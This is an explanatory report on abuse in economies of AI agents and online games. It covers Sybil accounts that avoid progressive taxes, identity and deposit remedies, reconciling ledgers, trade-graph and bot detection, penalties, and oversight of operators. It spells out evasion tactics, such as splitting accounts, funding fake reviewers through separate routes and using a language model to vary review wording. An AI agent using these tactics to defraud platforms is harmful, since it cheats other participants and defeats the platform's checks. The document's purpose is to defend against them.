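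Resets also discourage investment. An agent has no reason to buy equipment that takes 60 days to pay for itself when only 30 days are left, and nobody will lend money that the borrower can repay only after the reset. In an economy that uses dollar-backed tokens, erasing balances would mean taking people's money, and owners would withdraw it beforehand. Operators could still reset the privileges they grant themselves, such as request quotas, places in a queue and positions in a ranking. Early success would then earn an owner money without permanently securing the best position.

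## One owner with many accounts

Progressive taxes, equal grants and purchase limits all favor small accounts over large ones, so an owner can gain by splitting wealth among many accounts. AITRAP's daily tax bands are 25% up to 200 credits, 50% from 200 to 400 and 75% above 400. An owner who earns 1,000 credits in a day through one account pays 600 in tax, but only 250 if five accounts earn 200 each and pay 50 each.

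Computer scientists call the extra accounts Sybils, and call a rule Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by creating them. Game operators have dealt with extra accounts since the 1990s, but a player has to spend time playing each one. An owner of AI agents can copy an agent at almost no cost, and each copy runs itself.

### When splitting pays

Let T(x) be the charge on an account that holds or earns x. Splitting never lowers the total charge if, for any amounts a and b,

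T(a) + T(b) ≥ T(a + b)

For a grant or an allowance, the inequality points the other way, because the owner wants as much of it as possible. The results for an owner with 1,000 credits are:

| Rule | With one account | With five accounts | Does splitting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat tax of 40% | Pays 400 | Pays 400 | No |
| AITRAP's tax bands | Pays 600 | Pays 250 | Yes |
| Grant of 20 credits per account | Receives 20 | Receives 100 | Yes |
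| Cap of 300 credits per account | Keeps 300 | Keeps 1,000 | Yes |
| Purchase limit of 70 items per account | Buys 70 | Buys 350 | Yes |
| Fee of 10 credits per account | Pays 10 | Pays 50 | No |

No progressive tax on accounts can pass the test. The average rate of a progressive tax rises with the amount, so if an owner splits an amount across several accounts, each part is taxed at a lower average rate than the whole would be.

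Splitting a holding across several accounts doesn't change the flat tax owed on it, but it can increase the owner's share of the revenue if the operator pays every account equally. In the lone-giant economy, a 10% levy returned in equal shares cut the giant's holding from 55 units to 50.5. Suppose the giant's owner first opens 90 empty accounts. The 10 units of revenue are now divided among 100 accounts, so the owner pays 5.5 units, receives 9.1 and ends with 58.6, a gain of 3.6 units at the expense of the poorer agents.

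Charging a fee for every account can stop splitting, but it also takes the benefit of progressive rates away from honest owners. Under AITRAP's bands, an account that earns more than 400 credits a day pays 150 less than it would if all its income were taxed at 75%. A daily fee of 150 would cancel this saving, so those accounts would in effect pay a flat 75%. An honest owner whose only account earned 200 would lose all of it, 50 in tax and 150 in fees. An operator that wants progressive rates therefore has to know which accounts share an owner.

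### Rules that work without knowing the owner

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives a simple example of a reward that encourages splitting. Participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of identities they report, and each identity costs 0.1. If the others report three identities in total, a participant earns 2.4 after costs with one identity and 3.8 with two. Extending the calculation shows that earnings peak at about 6.8 with 14 identities. To make a second identity unprofitable, the cost per identity would have to rise to 1.5, or 60% of an honest participant's share.

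A reward divided in proportion to the money or work each account contributes is Sybil-proof, even if identities are free. Five accounts that contribute 20 each get the same total as one that contributes 100. But this doesn't help poorer participants catch up, because everyone gains in proportion to what they put in.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also consider shrinking the total reward as more identities join. If identities are free and all receive equal shares, each share has to fall by at least half whenever another identity joins, because otherwise an owner would earn more with two identities than with one. With a reward of 10, the operator could give four participants at most 1.25 each, or ten participants about 0.2 in total, and would have to withhold the rest.

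The limits are just as severe when an operator allocates a single scarce good, such as a computing slot. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) considers rules that always give out the whole good, treat all bidders alike, charge nothing to bidders who don't value it, and make honest bidding the best choice. It proves that the second-price auction is the only such rule that is Sybil-proof. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so an extra bid from the same owner can only raise the price. A lottery isn't Sybil-proof because an owner can improve their odds by opening more accounts.

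An operator that cannot identify owners may therefore have to sell to the highest bidder, who may simply be the richest. The theorem does leave some ways out:

- It does not apply to the sale of several units when each bidder wants only one.
- An operator can use other rules if it sometimes leaves the good unallocated.
- A lottery among bidders above a threshold, with an auction if nobody reaches it, is Sybil-proof in a weaker sense. Extra accounts don't pay on average as long as everyone else bids honestly from a single account.

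A Sybil-proof rule does not stop separate owners from colluding. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) treats resistance to collusion as a separate property.

Reputation scores have a similar problem. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises a proof by Cheng and Friedman that a score cannot be Sybil-proof if it treats all accounts symmetrically, although some asymmetric scores are. It also cites John Douceur, who showed that preventing Sybil attacks requires a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

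### Mules and multiple accounts in games

Ultima Online players could use only one of a subscription's characters at a time, but they kept some as mules, characters that exist only to benefit another character. According to Simpson, a player could send a mule into a dungeon to find the traps, letting it die a few times, and then send in the main character. Mules also made it risky to help newcomers, because any advantage for new characters could go to an experienced player's mule.

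The designers let players have more than one character, partly because other games did and a one-character limit would have been unpopular. Many people also role-played their characters separately, without using one to enrich another.

CCP Games encouraged EVE Online players to have several accounts, which let them run more factories at once, as Hooper notes. *Players and Accounts Courtesy of CCP Quant* (2015), a player's blog post with figures from the operator, reports that about two-thirds of players had only one account and 94% had three or fewer. Since the average was 1.5, the 6% with at least four accounts must have held at least 16% of all accounts, and possibly a larger share of activity.

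CCP restricted how players controlled their accounts. *Update regarding Multiboxing and input automation* (CCP Falcon, 2014) confirmed that people could play several accounts at once but banned input broadcasting, in which one key press or click controls many copies of the game. From January 2015, the penalty was a 30-day ban for a first offence and a permanent ban for a second. Players could still use broadcasting to log in or arrange their windows.

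PLEX, a token that players can buy with in-game currency to pay for game time, fell in price by about 10% after the announcement, according to EN24's *Jita PLEX Price Crashing!* (2014). Traders may have expected owners of large fleets to close accounts, but the drop was a reaction to the news, as enforcement was still more than a month away. A graph CCP's security team presented in 2015 showed very little remaining broadcasting. Players could still click through their windows one by one.

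World of Warcraft had similar problems. PC Gamer's *Blizzard is going to warn World of Warcraft multi-boxers* describes players who gathered resources with 20 accounts and moved them all to their main one. Blizzard, the game's operator, banned input-broadcasting software in November 2020. Its *Policy Update for Input Broadcasting* (2021) extended the ban to hardware and to any tool that automated or streamlined control of several accounts. Blizzard said mirrored accounts spoiled the game for the vast majority of players, who controlled one account at a time. Neither company's announcement includes figures on how its ban affected wealth.

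These bans work because a person has limited attention. They would do little against an owner of AI agents, who doesn't need to control each one. A restriction on transfers would work better. CCP's *Security Update* (2018) explains that punished accounts could receive characters but not send them to other accounts, and would soon be unable to extract skill points, which players can sell. This made it harder for owners to save their assets before a second offence.

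### Owners with thousands of agents

The number of accounts per owner is already much higher among agents than it was in EVE Online. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit registrations, so anyone could register millions more with a simple program. It also could not check whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a person with a script. Within days, the site's own count had passed 1.6 million, according to Fortune (2026).

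Ownership is also concentrated among agents registered under ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents and their reputations on public blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Most of these agents were placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

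Extra accounts can also help an owner win customers. The protocol stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can fund a new wallet and post a rating from there. On Base, a rating costs about $0.0027 in network fees. Where the maximum rating is 100, one top rating is enough to raise the typical agent's average to 90.

### Tying agents to a responsible owner

The most direct remedy is to give each agent an identifier that can be traced to its owner. The owner registers once with a trusted issuer and signs a credential for each agent. A platform can then add up the holdings of all agents with the same owner before it applies a tax band or a limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that other agents also be able to see when several agents share an owner. Tomašev and colleagues think the infrastructure for agent economies needs to include verifiable credentials.

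With full visibility, owners would lose a good deal of privacy, because competitors could follow all of a company's agents and learn what it was buying. A milder design would give each owner one permanent pseudonym per platform, different on each platform. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* summarises work by Friedman and Resnick, who showed how to use standard cryptography to create pseudonyms that are free but impossible to replace. With this design, a platform could count an owner's agents without learning the owner's name, but it could not detect an owner who spread agents across several platforms.

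Identifiers also make an economy less open, since someone has to decide which issuers to trust and what to do about people without documents. Owners can evade the system by setting up shell companies or paying other people to register, so the owner on record for a valid credential may not be the real one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identities tied to an accountable human, and the threats it lists include a swarm of individually valid agents and owners who deny responsibility for what their agents do.

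Proof of personhood is meant to let each human register only once. Some systems use biometric data or social connections. Others use "pseudonym parties", in-person events where people collect their credentials, all held at the same time so that nobody can attend two. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that these methods do not work on agents, because an agent has no body and anyone can copy it. But they can work on the agents' owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each person one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it.

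Biometric checks require sensitive data that people cannot change after a leak, and physical meetings exclude anyone who can't attend. Companies need separate rules because they are not people, and a firm with 1,000 employees should not get 1,000 allowances. People can also rent out their credentials. Under AITRAP's bands, an extra account can save a rich owner 150 credits a day, so the owner could offer someone 100 a day for a credential and still profit.

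These remedies are still mostly proposals. ERC-8004 gives agents identifiers but does not establish who is behind them, and owners can transfer an identity to someone else. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that, as of May 2026, no standard guaranteed that two agents were distinct participants.

### Deposits and entry fees

An operator can also make each identity expensive without asking who owns it. This protects privacy, but it excludes honest newcomers who cannot pay. It works only if owners pay separately for every account.

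Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, studied what happens when one resource, such as a phone number, can support several accounts. If a number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account also costs c, then the cost of g accounts is

separate numbers: g × (K + c)

shared numbers: K × (g / m, rounded up) + g × c

Suppose that a number costs $1 and supports five accounts, and that each account costs another $0.10. The operator expects 100 accounts to cost $110, but an owner who shares numbers pays only $30. The three main ways to respond have very different effects:

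| Operator's response | Cost to an honest owner with one account | Cost per account to an owner with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.10 | $0.30 |
| Make numbers $1 more expensive | $2.10 | $0.50 |
| Add $1 to the cost of each account | $2.10 | $1.30 |
| Allow one account per number | $1.10 | $1.10 |

Raising the price of phone numbers mainly hurts honest owners, while limiting how many accounts can share a number affects only owners with several accounts. That limit can still be unfair to a family or small business that shares a number.

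Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that the usual estimate overstated the cost of fake accounts by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also examined Tor, an anonymity network that runs on volunteers' servers. In 2023, Tor raised its limit on servers per internet address from two to eight. In their model, this made it 8% to 72% cheaper to take over a quarter of the directories that help users find hidden services, depending on the price of addresses relative to servers.

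A refundable deposit is a much weaker deterrent than its size suggests, because the owner loses only the use of the money. If money earns 5% a year, a deposit would have to be about 1.1 million credits to cost an owner 150 credits a day. A rich owner could afford this more easily than a newcomer. The operator can use a much smaller deposit if it confiscates the money when it catches an owner splitting, but then it needs a way to identify owners.

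A one-time entry fee loses its effect as an account ages. An extra account that saves its owner 150 credits a day recovers a 1,500-credit fee in ten days. Waiting periods have a similar weakness. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which designs a reputation system for agents, calls its own waiting period a weak barrier against patient attackers. It recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities and setting registration costs per owner instead of per agent.

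Operators can also design a system so that extra identities do not matter. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much honest agents can lose to dishonest ones. Each payment uses up some of the credit that honest agents have extended to the attackers as a group, and attackers cannot increase that credit by opening new accounts. Losses stayed within the limit in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. However, admitting a payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, while the average x402 payment in Hodge's count was about $0.26. The system protects buyers from fraud, but it would not stop an owner from using many accounts to collect grants or avoid taxes.

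### Linking accounts by behaviour

When owners do not identify themselves, an operator can look for signs that accounts share an owner. Hooper matched EVE Online accounts by email address, which works only if players enter the same address each time and keep it up to date. A player with a different address for every account is counted as several people, so wealth in the game could be more concentrated than reported.

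Xiong and colleagues grouped ERC-8004's reviewers by funding source, much as Ling and colleagues did with x402 wallets. On this basis they flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Within the largest groups, reviewers moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels. After the researchers removed all flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no reviews left.

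As with x402, a shared funding source does not prove a shared owner, since an exchange may fund thousands of customers from one wallet. Owners who know this method can also evade it by funding each wallet through a different route, and they can easily use a language model to vary the wording and timing of reviews. Patterns of trade between accounts are harder to disguise because the owner must eventually combine the gains.

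On a public blockchain, this kind of analysis uses data anyone can see, although it may reveal connections that honest owners wanted to keep private. A private platform would need login, device and payment records. ERC-8004 leaves the task to outside services, and Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating systems its designers had expected did not yet exist. They recommend limiting the combined influence of each group of linked reviewers.

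### When separate owners look like one

An operator that links accounts can also make the opposite error and treat unrelated agents as one owner's. Agents that run on the same language model may write similar messages, choose the same supplier and respond to news at the same moment. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests that a model's fingerprint might help define a distinct agent. But an operator that relied on fingerprints would count thousands of customers who use the same popular model as one, and could miss an owner who ran a different model in each account. Lei and Lei could not rule out that owners did this on AITRAP.

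Even a small error rate can produce large false groups, because wrong links join into chains. Suppose 1,000 unrelated agents use the same model, and a detector wrongly links 0.2% of all pairs at random. Each agent then has about two false links on average. If the operator assumes that all agents connected by a chain of links share an owner, about 800 of the 1,000 fall into one group. Requiring several independent signs for each link would help, but similar writing and similar timing are not independent if both come from the model.

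Shared infrastructure can also make ownership look more concentrated than it is. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 newly registered agents and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. A count made at registration would have shown a single owner for all 6,975. The service platform Olas held 605 agents in one contract, each linked to a different service.

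If an operator wrongly merged five independent owners who each earned 200 credits on AITRAP, their combined tax would rise from 250 to 600 credits, or from 50 to 120 each. A flat tax would avoid this, because the total bill does not depend on how the operator groups accounts. With progressive rates, the operator could ask for proof of separate ownership when accounts behave similarly, and apply the higher rate only if the owners cannot provide it.

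## Finding abuse in the ledger and acting on it

An operator that knows who owns each account still has to work out which owners are cheating. It should first look for surplus goods, which show that something is wrong but not who is responsible. Next, it can look for owners with an unusual share of one market, which narrows the search to a few, and follow their trades to see where the gains went. Evidence of automation should come last, because it is easy to disguise and proves very little among AI agents.

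### Reconciling every item

For each item, the operator can compare the amount that exists with the amount that should exist:

expected stock = opening stock + amount created − amount destroyed

Suppose a game starts the month with 10,000 units of an alloy, and its logs record that players made 2,000 units and used up 1,500. There should be 10,500 units left. If a count shows 11,300, the 800-unit discrepancy comes from a duplication bug or a gap in the logs.

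This check would have missed the starbase exploit in EVE Online if the game had logged the free batches as ordinary production. The operator also has to compare output with inputs. If each unit of alloy takes two units of ore, 2,000 units of alloy require 4,000 units of ore. If the factories used only 3,000, a quarter of the alloy was made without ore.

Both checks need good records. CCP Lilith admits that the starbase logs were too poor for staff to diagnose problems when players first reported the bug. Reconciliation also cannot detect a bad formula that the software applies as written. The loyalty points that players farmed in 2012 would have balanced, although the sudden rise in the number issued should have attracted attention.

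### Each owner's share of each market

The starbase exploit's earnings equaled at most about 0.7% of the value players traded on EVE Online's market in 2008, so it was hardly visible in market totals. The pattern was much clearer when CCP looked at individual traders. Until June 2008, the ten main exploiters' sales of ferrogel, one of the duplicated materials, had grown more slowly than the market. Then their sales rose sharply while the price fell.

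CCP already knew whom to look for when it drew that chart. An operator without this knowledge would have to calculate every owner's share of every market and look for sudden changes. Suppose total sales of a material rise from 10,000 to 12,000 units a month, while one owner's sales rise from 200 to 2,000. New demand could explain the 20% growth in the total, but the owner's share has gone from 2% to 17%. An honest producer who built new factories could show the same increase, so the operator should check whether the owner obtained enough raw materials to make what it sold.

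### Stars and chains in the trade graph

A trade graph shows accounts as points and transfers as lines between them. It is especially useful against gold farming, which means producing game currency to sell to other players for real money, because gold farmers often use many accounts and have to pool the currency before they can sell it.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018), in *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, looked for such groups in about 6 million trades from the Korean game Lineage:

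1. For each week, they built a graph of who had traded with whom.
2. An algorithm divided the graph into communities whose members traded mostly with each other.
3. A second algorithm sorted the communities by shape, using measures such as how many partners each member had and how unevenly the community shared out its connections.
4. The researchers compared how members of each type played, earned and spent, to judge which communities were selling gold.

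They then checked how many members the operator had banned for using bots:

| Shape of community | Share of traders | Banned for using bots | Likely members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One giant component | 10% | 10% | Ordinary players |
| Large stars | 37% | 66% | Professional gold farmers |
| Small stars | 33% | 23% | Less organised sellers |
| Chains | 16% | 11% | Traders passing on their stock |
| Small isolated groups | 4% | 8% | Ordinary players |

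In a large star, many farmers send what they collect to a few accounts at the centre. The high ban rate supports this interpretation, but it would be weaker evidence if the operator had also used trading patterns to decide whom to ban.

The chains formed because Lineage restricted characters that used its shops more than forty times in a week. A trader who reached the limit handed everything to another character and took it back later. Members of chains held more assets than members of any other type of group, but were banned at about the same rate as ordinary players. A search for bots alone would have missed most chain members.

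Illegal gold selling also became more concentrated over time. Many groups competed on a young server, while a few very large ones dominated an old server. Lee and colleagues suggest that the surviving groups were organised in layers, so they could lose one part without collapsing. If so, bans that remove only the badly organised groups could leave more of the market to the strongest ones.

A one-way transfer is weak evidence of abuse by itself. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017) found that 81% of trades between ordinary users of a game involved no payment. People give things to friends and move goods between their own characters. Repeated gifts from many accounts to the same one are more suspicious.

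### Looking for automation

*Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) studied 88 days of records from the online game Aion. The operator had identified 7,702 of the 49,739 characters as bots. The bots played far longer than people and concentrated on profitable activities. About 60% of the bots harvested more than 5,000 items in a day, while a person could hardly harvest 1,000.

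The researchers gave 62 such measures to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. It detected 74% of the bots, and about 96% of the characters it flagged were on the operator's list. Some of the apparent false alarms seem to have been characters whose players had used a bot for a while.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs*, describe a newer system that the game company NC has used since late 2024. It looks for groups of characters that move together:

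1. The game records each character's position once a minute.
2. A model turns every 16 minutes of movement into a list of numbers, so that similar routes get similar numbers, and averages the lists over the day.
3. A clustering algorithm picks out groups of at least four characters with nearly the same average, because one person can hardly control four characters for long.

In tests on two games, NC confirmed 91% and 85% of the groups as bots by its own criteria at the strictest setting. A looser setting caught about three times as many characters, but the confirmed shares fell to 84% and 80%. NC almost always uses the strictest setting because wrongful penalties harm it more than catching the extra bots helps. These figures don't measure what share of all bots the system finds.

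The system only suggests groups for people to review, and reviewers have found trades particularly useful in their reviews. Members of the suggested groups often bought items at absurdly high prices, which is a way of handing over money. At least two members had paid the same account in 79% to 81% of the groups with such purchases in one game and 70% to 75% in the other, compared with 1% to 2% and 17% to 18% of random groups.

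### When every participant is automated

Playing all day is evidence of cheating only where the rules require a human player. In an agent economy, it is normal for an account to work around the clock and never chat. One of NC's games already has a similar problem. Its built-in automatic mode lets honest players' characters hunt near one spot for hours, so reviewers can't treat characters staying together as sufficient evidence of cheating.

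Similar behaviour is also weaker evidence of common ownership among agents, since unrelated owners may use the same language model. Cheats adapt to whatever the operator measures. *Show Me Your Account* (2019) describes bot makers who worked out detection patterns and made their programs imitate people.

Reconciliation needs almost no change for agent economies, because it detects duplicated tokens regardless of who made them. Market shares are also still useful if the operator can identify owners. The trade graph is harder to interpret, because a thousand agents sending their income to one account could be a gold farm or a company's agents sending their income to their employer. This pattern is good evidence of a common owner, so the operator can use it to apply limits per owner. To prove abuse, the operator also needs to find something the rules forbid, such as goods made without inputs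 or reward-earning sales between accounts with the same owner.

### False alarms and graded penalties

Even an accurate test can accuse more honest owners than cheats when cheating is rare. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 accounts are abusive, and a test catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The operator can then apply a second check that confirms 90% of the abusive accounts it sees and 2% of the honest ones:

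| | Abusive accounts | Honest accounts | Share that is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the test | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 8,550 | 198 | 98% |

The random forest in the Aion study has the same problem. Its precision of 96% came from data in which 15% of characters were bots. If 1% were bots and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, 55% of the flagged characters would be bots.

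The second check helps this much only if it uses different evidence from the first. A test of playing time followed by a test of items harvested would catch the same enthusiasts twice. Mark Gerhard, then chief executive of RuneScape's operator, Jagex, wrote in *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions* that two of the game's three top-ranked players averaged about 13 hours a day. If half of the honest accounts in the example failed the second check, 4,950 would remain flagged and only 63% of the confirmed accounts would be abusive. Missing inputs or payments to a common collector would be better evidence, because long hours alone do not produce them.

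An operator can also match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. After the first test, the operator might only delay withdrawals for a day. After the second, it can hold the disputed gains until the owner has had a chance to respond. A person should review the case before any permanent ban. Even a short delay can hurt an agent with small reserves, so the operator should freeze only the disputed amount where possible.

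Games already use graded penalties. In Aion, accounts collect penalty points until the operator blocks them, although Kang and colleagues note that some bots avoid collecting enough to be blocked. Jagex promised in *Game Integrity* to give players it had caught trading for real money one warning, with possible bans and loss of wealth if they did it again. After a 2024 tournament, Jagex banned 260 accounts and disqualified another 268 without banning them (*Deadman*, 2024).

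### What each response achieves

| Response | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the gains | Returns the cheat to the starting position | Leaves no penalty for trying |
| Confiscating everything | Takes honest wealth as well as the gains | Misses money that has left the economy |
| Ban | Stops further abuse from that account | The owner can open another account |
| Reward for an early report | Shortens the time a flaw stays open | Must compete with the profit from using the flaw |
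| Full rollback | Restores everyone's earlier balance | Cancels honest trades too |

None of the first three compensates victims unless the operator can work out who lost what and pays them.

Suppose a cheat gains g, the chance of being caught is p, and the account also holds honest wealth w. If the operator confiscates everything when it catches the cheat, then

expected profit = (1 − p) × g − p × w

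Suppose an account owner can gain 100 from abuse, with a 20% chance of being caught. If the operator only reverses the gains, the owner's expected profit is 80, however much the account holds. Confiscating the whole account deters the owner only if it also holds more than 400 of honest wealth. This doesn't deter an owner who creates a new account for the abuse, because that account holds almost nothing else.

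A reward for reporting the flaw would then have to exceed 80 to attract an owner who cares only about money. If the owner also risked losing 300 of honest wealth, the expected profit from cheating would fall to 20, so a reward of 25 would be enough. Rewards therefore work better when the owner has honest wealth to lose.

Speed matters most for a full rollback. In an economy with 1,000 honest trades a minute, rolling back one day would cancel 1.44 million of them, and the operator could not recover payments or services that had already left the economy. A full rollback would not be feasible after an exploit that lasted for years, as the starbase bug did. Rolling back individual accounts is more practical. According to the Old School RuneScape Wiki, Jagex can reset a player's skills or wealth before banning them.

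### RuneScape's limits on trade

Jagex's struggle with gold farmers shows how hard it is to stop abuse even with all of these powers. By 2007, bans were not stopping the sellers, who opened new accounts, so the company tried to make it impossible for them to deliver gold to buyers.

In December of that year, Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes* announced a limit on unbalanced trades, in which one side gives much more than it receives. Players could gain or lose only 3,000 gold pieces every 15 minutes through such trades. The rule applied at once to most new accounts and to everyone else from January. Jagex also closed other routes for transferring wealth. Players could no longer see valuable items that someone else had dropped, and a dead character's possessions went into a grave that others could not loot. Players could also no longer kill and rob each other in an area called the Wilderness.

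In mid-2008, 5 million gold pieces cost about $20, according to *Current Analysis and Future Research Agenda on "Gold Farming"* (Heeks, 2008). A seller who kept to the limit would have needed more than 17 days of continuous trading to deliver them.

After the limits took effect, Heeks found that bots had largely disappeared but gold selling continued by other methods, at close to the old exchange rate. Sales could still have fallen a great deal, since a stable price does not show how much gold changed hands. Honest players complained that the changes had damaged the game, and some renamed it "Ruinedscape". They could no longer make large gifts to friends or fight over valuable possessions in the old way.

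Jagex tried to soften the effects by adding new ways to share loot and help others train. *Unbalanced Trade Removal* also gave paying members a trade limit of up to 30,000 gold pieces, depending on how many quests they had completed. Mod Mark's *Trade margin increase* later announced a maximum of 60,000. Tying the limit to quests was sensible because every account had to earn its own allowance. But at the highest limit, delivering 5 million gold pieces would have taken less than a day.

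In December 2010, Gerhard asked players whether to restore free trade and the old Wilderness. Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade Vote* warned them that this would make cheating worse. More than 1.2 million people voted and 91% were in favour, according to Jagex's *RuneScape Referendum*. The old rules returned on 1 February 2011.

By October, Jagex was losing ground to the bots, and its chief operating officer wrote that "the war is not going in our favour" in a letter copied to pastebin.ca (2011). Bots had declined when the limits came in and returned after Jagex lifted the limits, which is fairly good evidence that the restrictions worked against them. The vote suggests that most players who took part thought the drawbacks outweighed this benefit.

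The rule would be hard to apply in an agent economy. Jagex could identify unbalanced trades because every item had a market value. On x402, the ledger shows the payment but not the data or service the buyer receives, so every honest purchase looks like a one-way transfer.

### The bots of 2011 and after

On 25 October 2011, Jagex released an update that broke most of the bot programs then in use. PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day* reports that player activity fell by 60% and that Jagex estimated it had disabled 98% of bots. Guinness World Records' *Most bots banned in a week* credits Jagex with 7.7 million bans in one week.

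The exact figures are uncertain. PC Gamer counts 1.5 million bans on the day itself, but Jagex's *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All* had already given that number for bans before the update. People were creating 100,000 to 200,000 bot accounts a day, enough to replace 7.7 million accounts in about six to eleven weeks, so the bans could have a lasting effect only if the update kept working.

In Engadget's *Free for All* (2011), a Jagex vice-president said the company believed botting would "not return in its current form". Mod MMG later admitted that bot makers had adapted and were back to their old volumes within a year, although Jagex was banning their accounts faster.

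Jagex had more success when it competed with the sellers for customers. In September 2013, it introduced Bonds, which players could buy from it for about $5 and legally trade to other players for in-game wealth. The recipient could use the Bond to pay for membership. MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* reports that this cut the wealth generated by gold farming by more than 80%. Bonds came alongside better bot detection, so they may not account for the whole drop. They also let people with more real money buy a stronger position in the game, which could increase concentration.

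Jagex also brought back trade limits, but only for new free accounts. Its *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* predicted that this would make disposable accounts a hundred times less effective. This rule was better targeted than the 2007 one because it left established players alone.

Abuse continued in Old School RuneScape, where Jagex banned 237,923 bots in one month, according to its *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017). This figure does not show how many bots remain, because a large number of bans can result from good detection, cheap replacement accounts or both.

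Closing one route for real-money trading also moved some of it elsewhere. Jagex traced 38% of its bans for such trading to the Duel Arena, where players bet on fights. Two years after Jagex banned the arena from Old School RuneScape, GamesRadar+ reported that the company was banning "deathmatching", fights to the death for agreed items, because of its links to real-money trading.

A general tax did not solve the problem either. Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022), in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, found that the price of illegally sold gold barely changed when Old School RuneScape introduced its exchange tax.

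### Who watches the operator

An operator that can create, move and confiscate wealth can also abuse those powers. In 2018, Jagex dismissed an employee who had taken 45 billion coins from an Old School RuneScape player, according to PC Gamer's *Jagex moderator fired for stealing 45 billion coins*. Esports News UK's *Jagex fires member of Old School RuneScape team for 'gross misuse'* (2018) reports that the company restored the victims' property and involved the police. Heeks describes a senior manager at the Chinese company Shanda who duplicated rare items in Legend of Mir 2 and, with two accomplices, made $250,000 in a year.

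After the starbase exploit, CCP's internal affairs department investigated the staff who had handled the early reports and found no involvement. Before publishing its preliminary findings, CCP also showed them to the Council of Stellar Management, a group of elected player representatives, which gave feedback and discussed possible fines. The council could not have replaced an independent investigation, because it depended on CCP for information and CCP had checked its members too.

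CCP also publishes monthly economic reports on the game's main faucets and sinks, which help players notice when the money supply is growing too fast. But these totals would not have exposed the starbase exploit, and publishing every owner's trades would help cartels and invade privacy. An outside auditor with confidential access to the full ledger could check both the totals and the operator's own accounts.

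AITRAP, the platform with 22 agents, is more open to audit because outsiders can query its records. Lei and Lei compared 382 tax entries with the published tax bands, and all matched. Similar checks exposed the differences between the announced and actual rewards. The platform also lets any agent file a claim and any other agent challenge it by putting up a stake. However, the platform's creator led the study and still controls the code.

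Appeals are difficult because an operator that explains its evidence may teach cheats how to avoid detection. NC can show an accused player a map of their movements, but it keeps its confirmation criteria secret. Jagex waited a random few days before banning a detected bot so that bot makers could not tell what had given them away. Many players appealed because the delayed ban arrived while they were playing normally. Mod MMG treated these appeals as mistaken and said the system identified bots with "100% certainty", which no test can guarantee. A reviewer outside the enforcement team, with access to the secret evidence, could correct errors without publishing the method.

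### Without a central operator

A public blockchain replaces some of these functions but not others:

| Function | Central operator | Blockchain without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the money supply | Uses its own records | Anyone can check tokens on the ledger |
| Linking accounts to owners | Has login and payment records | Outsiders can study only public activity |
| Stopping an abusive account | Can ban it everywhere | Each service has to refuse it separately |
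| Reversing a theft | Can edit balances | Usually needs the recipient's consent |
| Hearing an appeal | Can appoint a reviewer | Nobody has general authority |

Participants can still act together in an emergency. In 2016, most of Ethereum's users accepted a change to its ledger that returned money taken from an investment fund called The DAO, while a minority kept using the old version. Reaching such an agreement is too slow and divisive for ordinary cases of abuse.

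The issuer of a token can act faster by freezing an address, but an issuer that can do this has much of an operator's power over the token and needs similar oversight. The same is true of anyone who runs a shared blocklist. If most services refuse the accounts on it, an owner whose account is listed by mistake is in effect banned, and the economy needs somebody who can reverse the ban.
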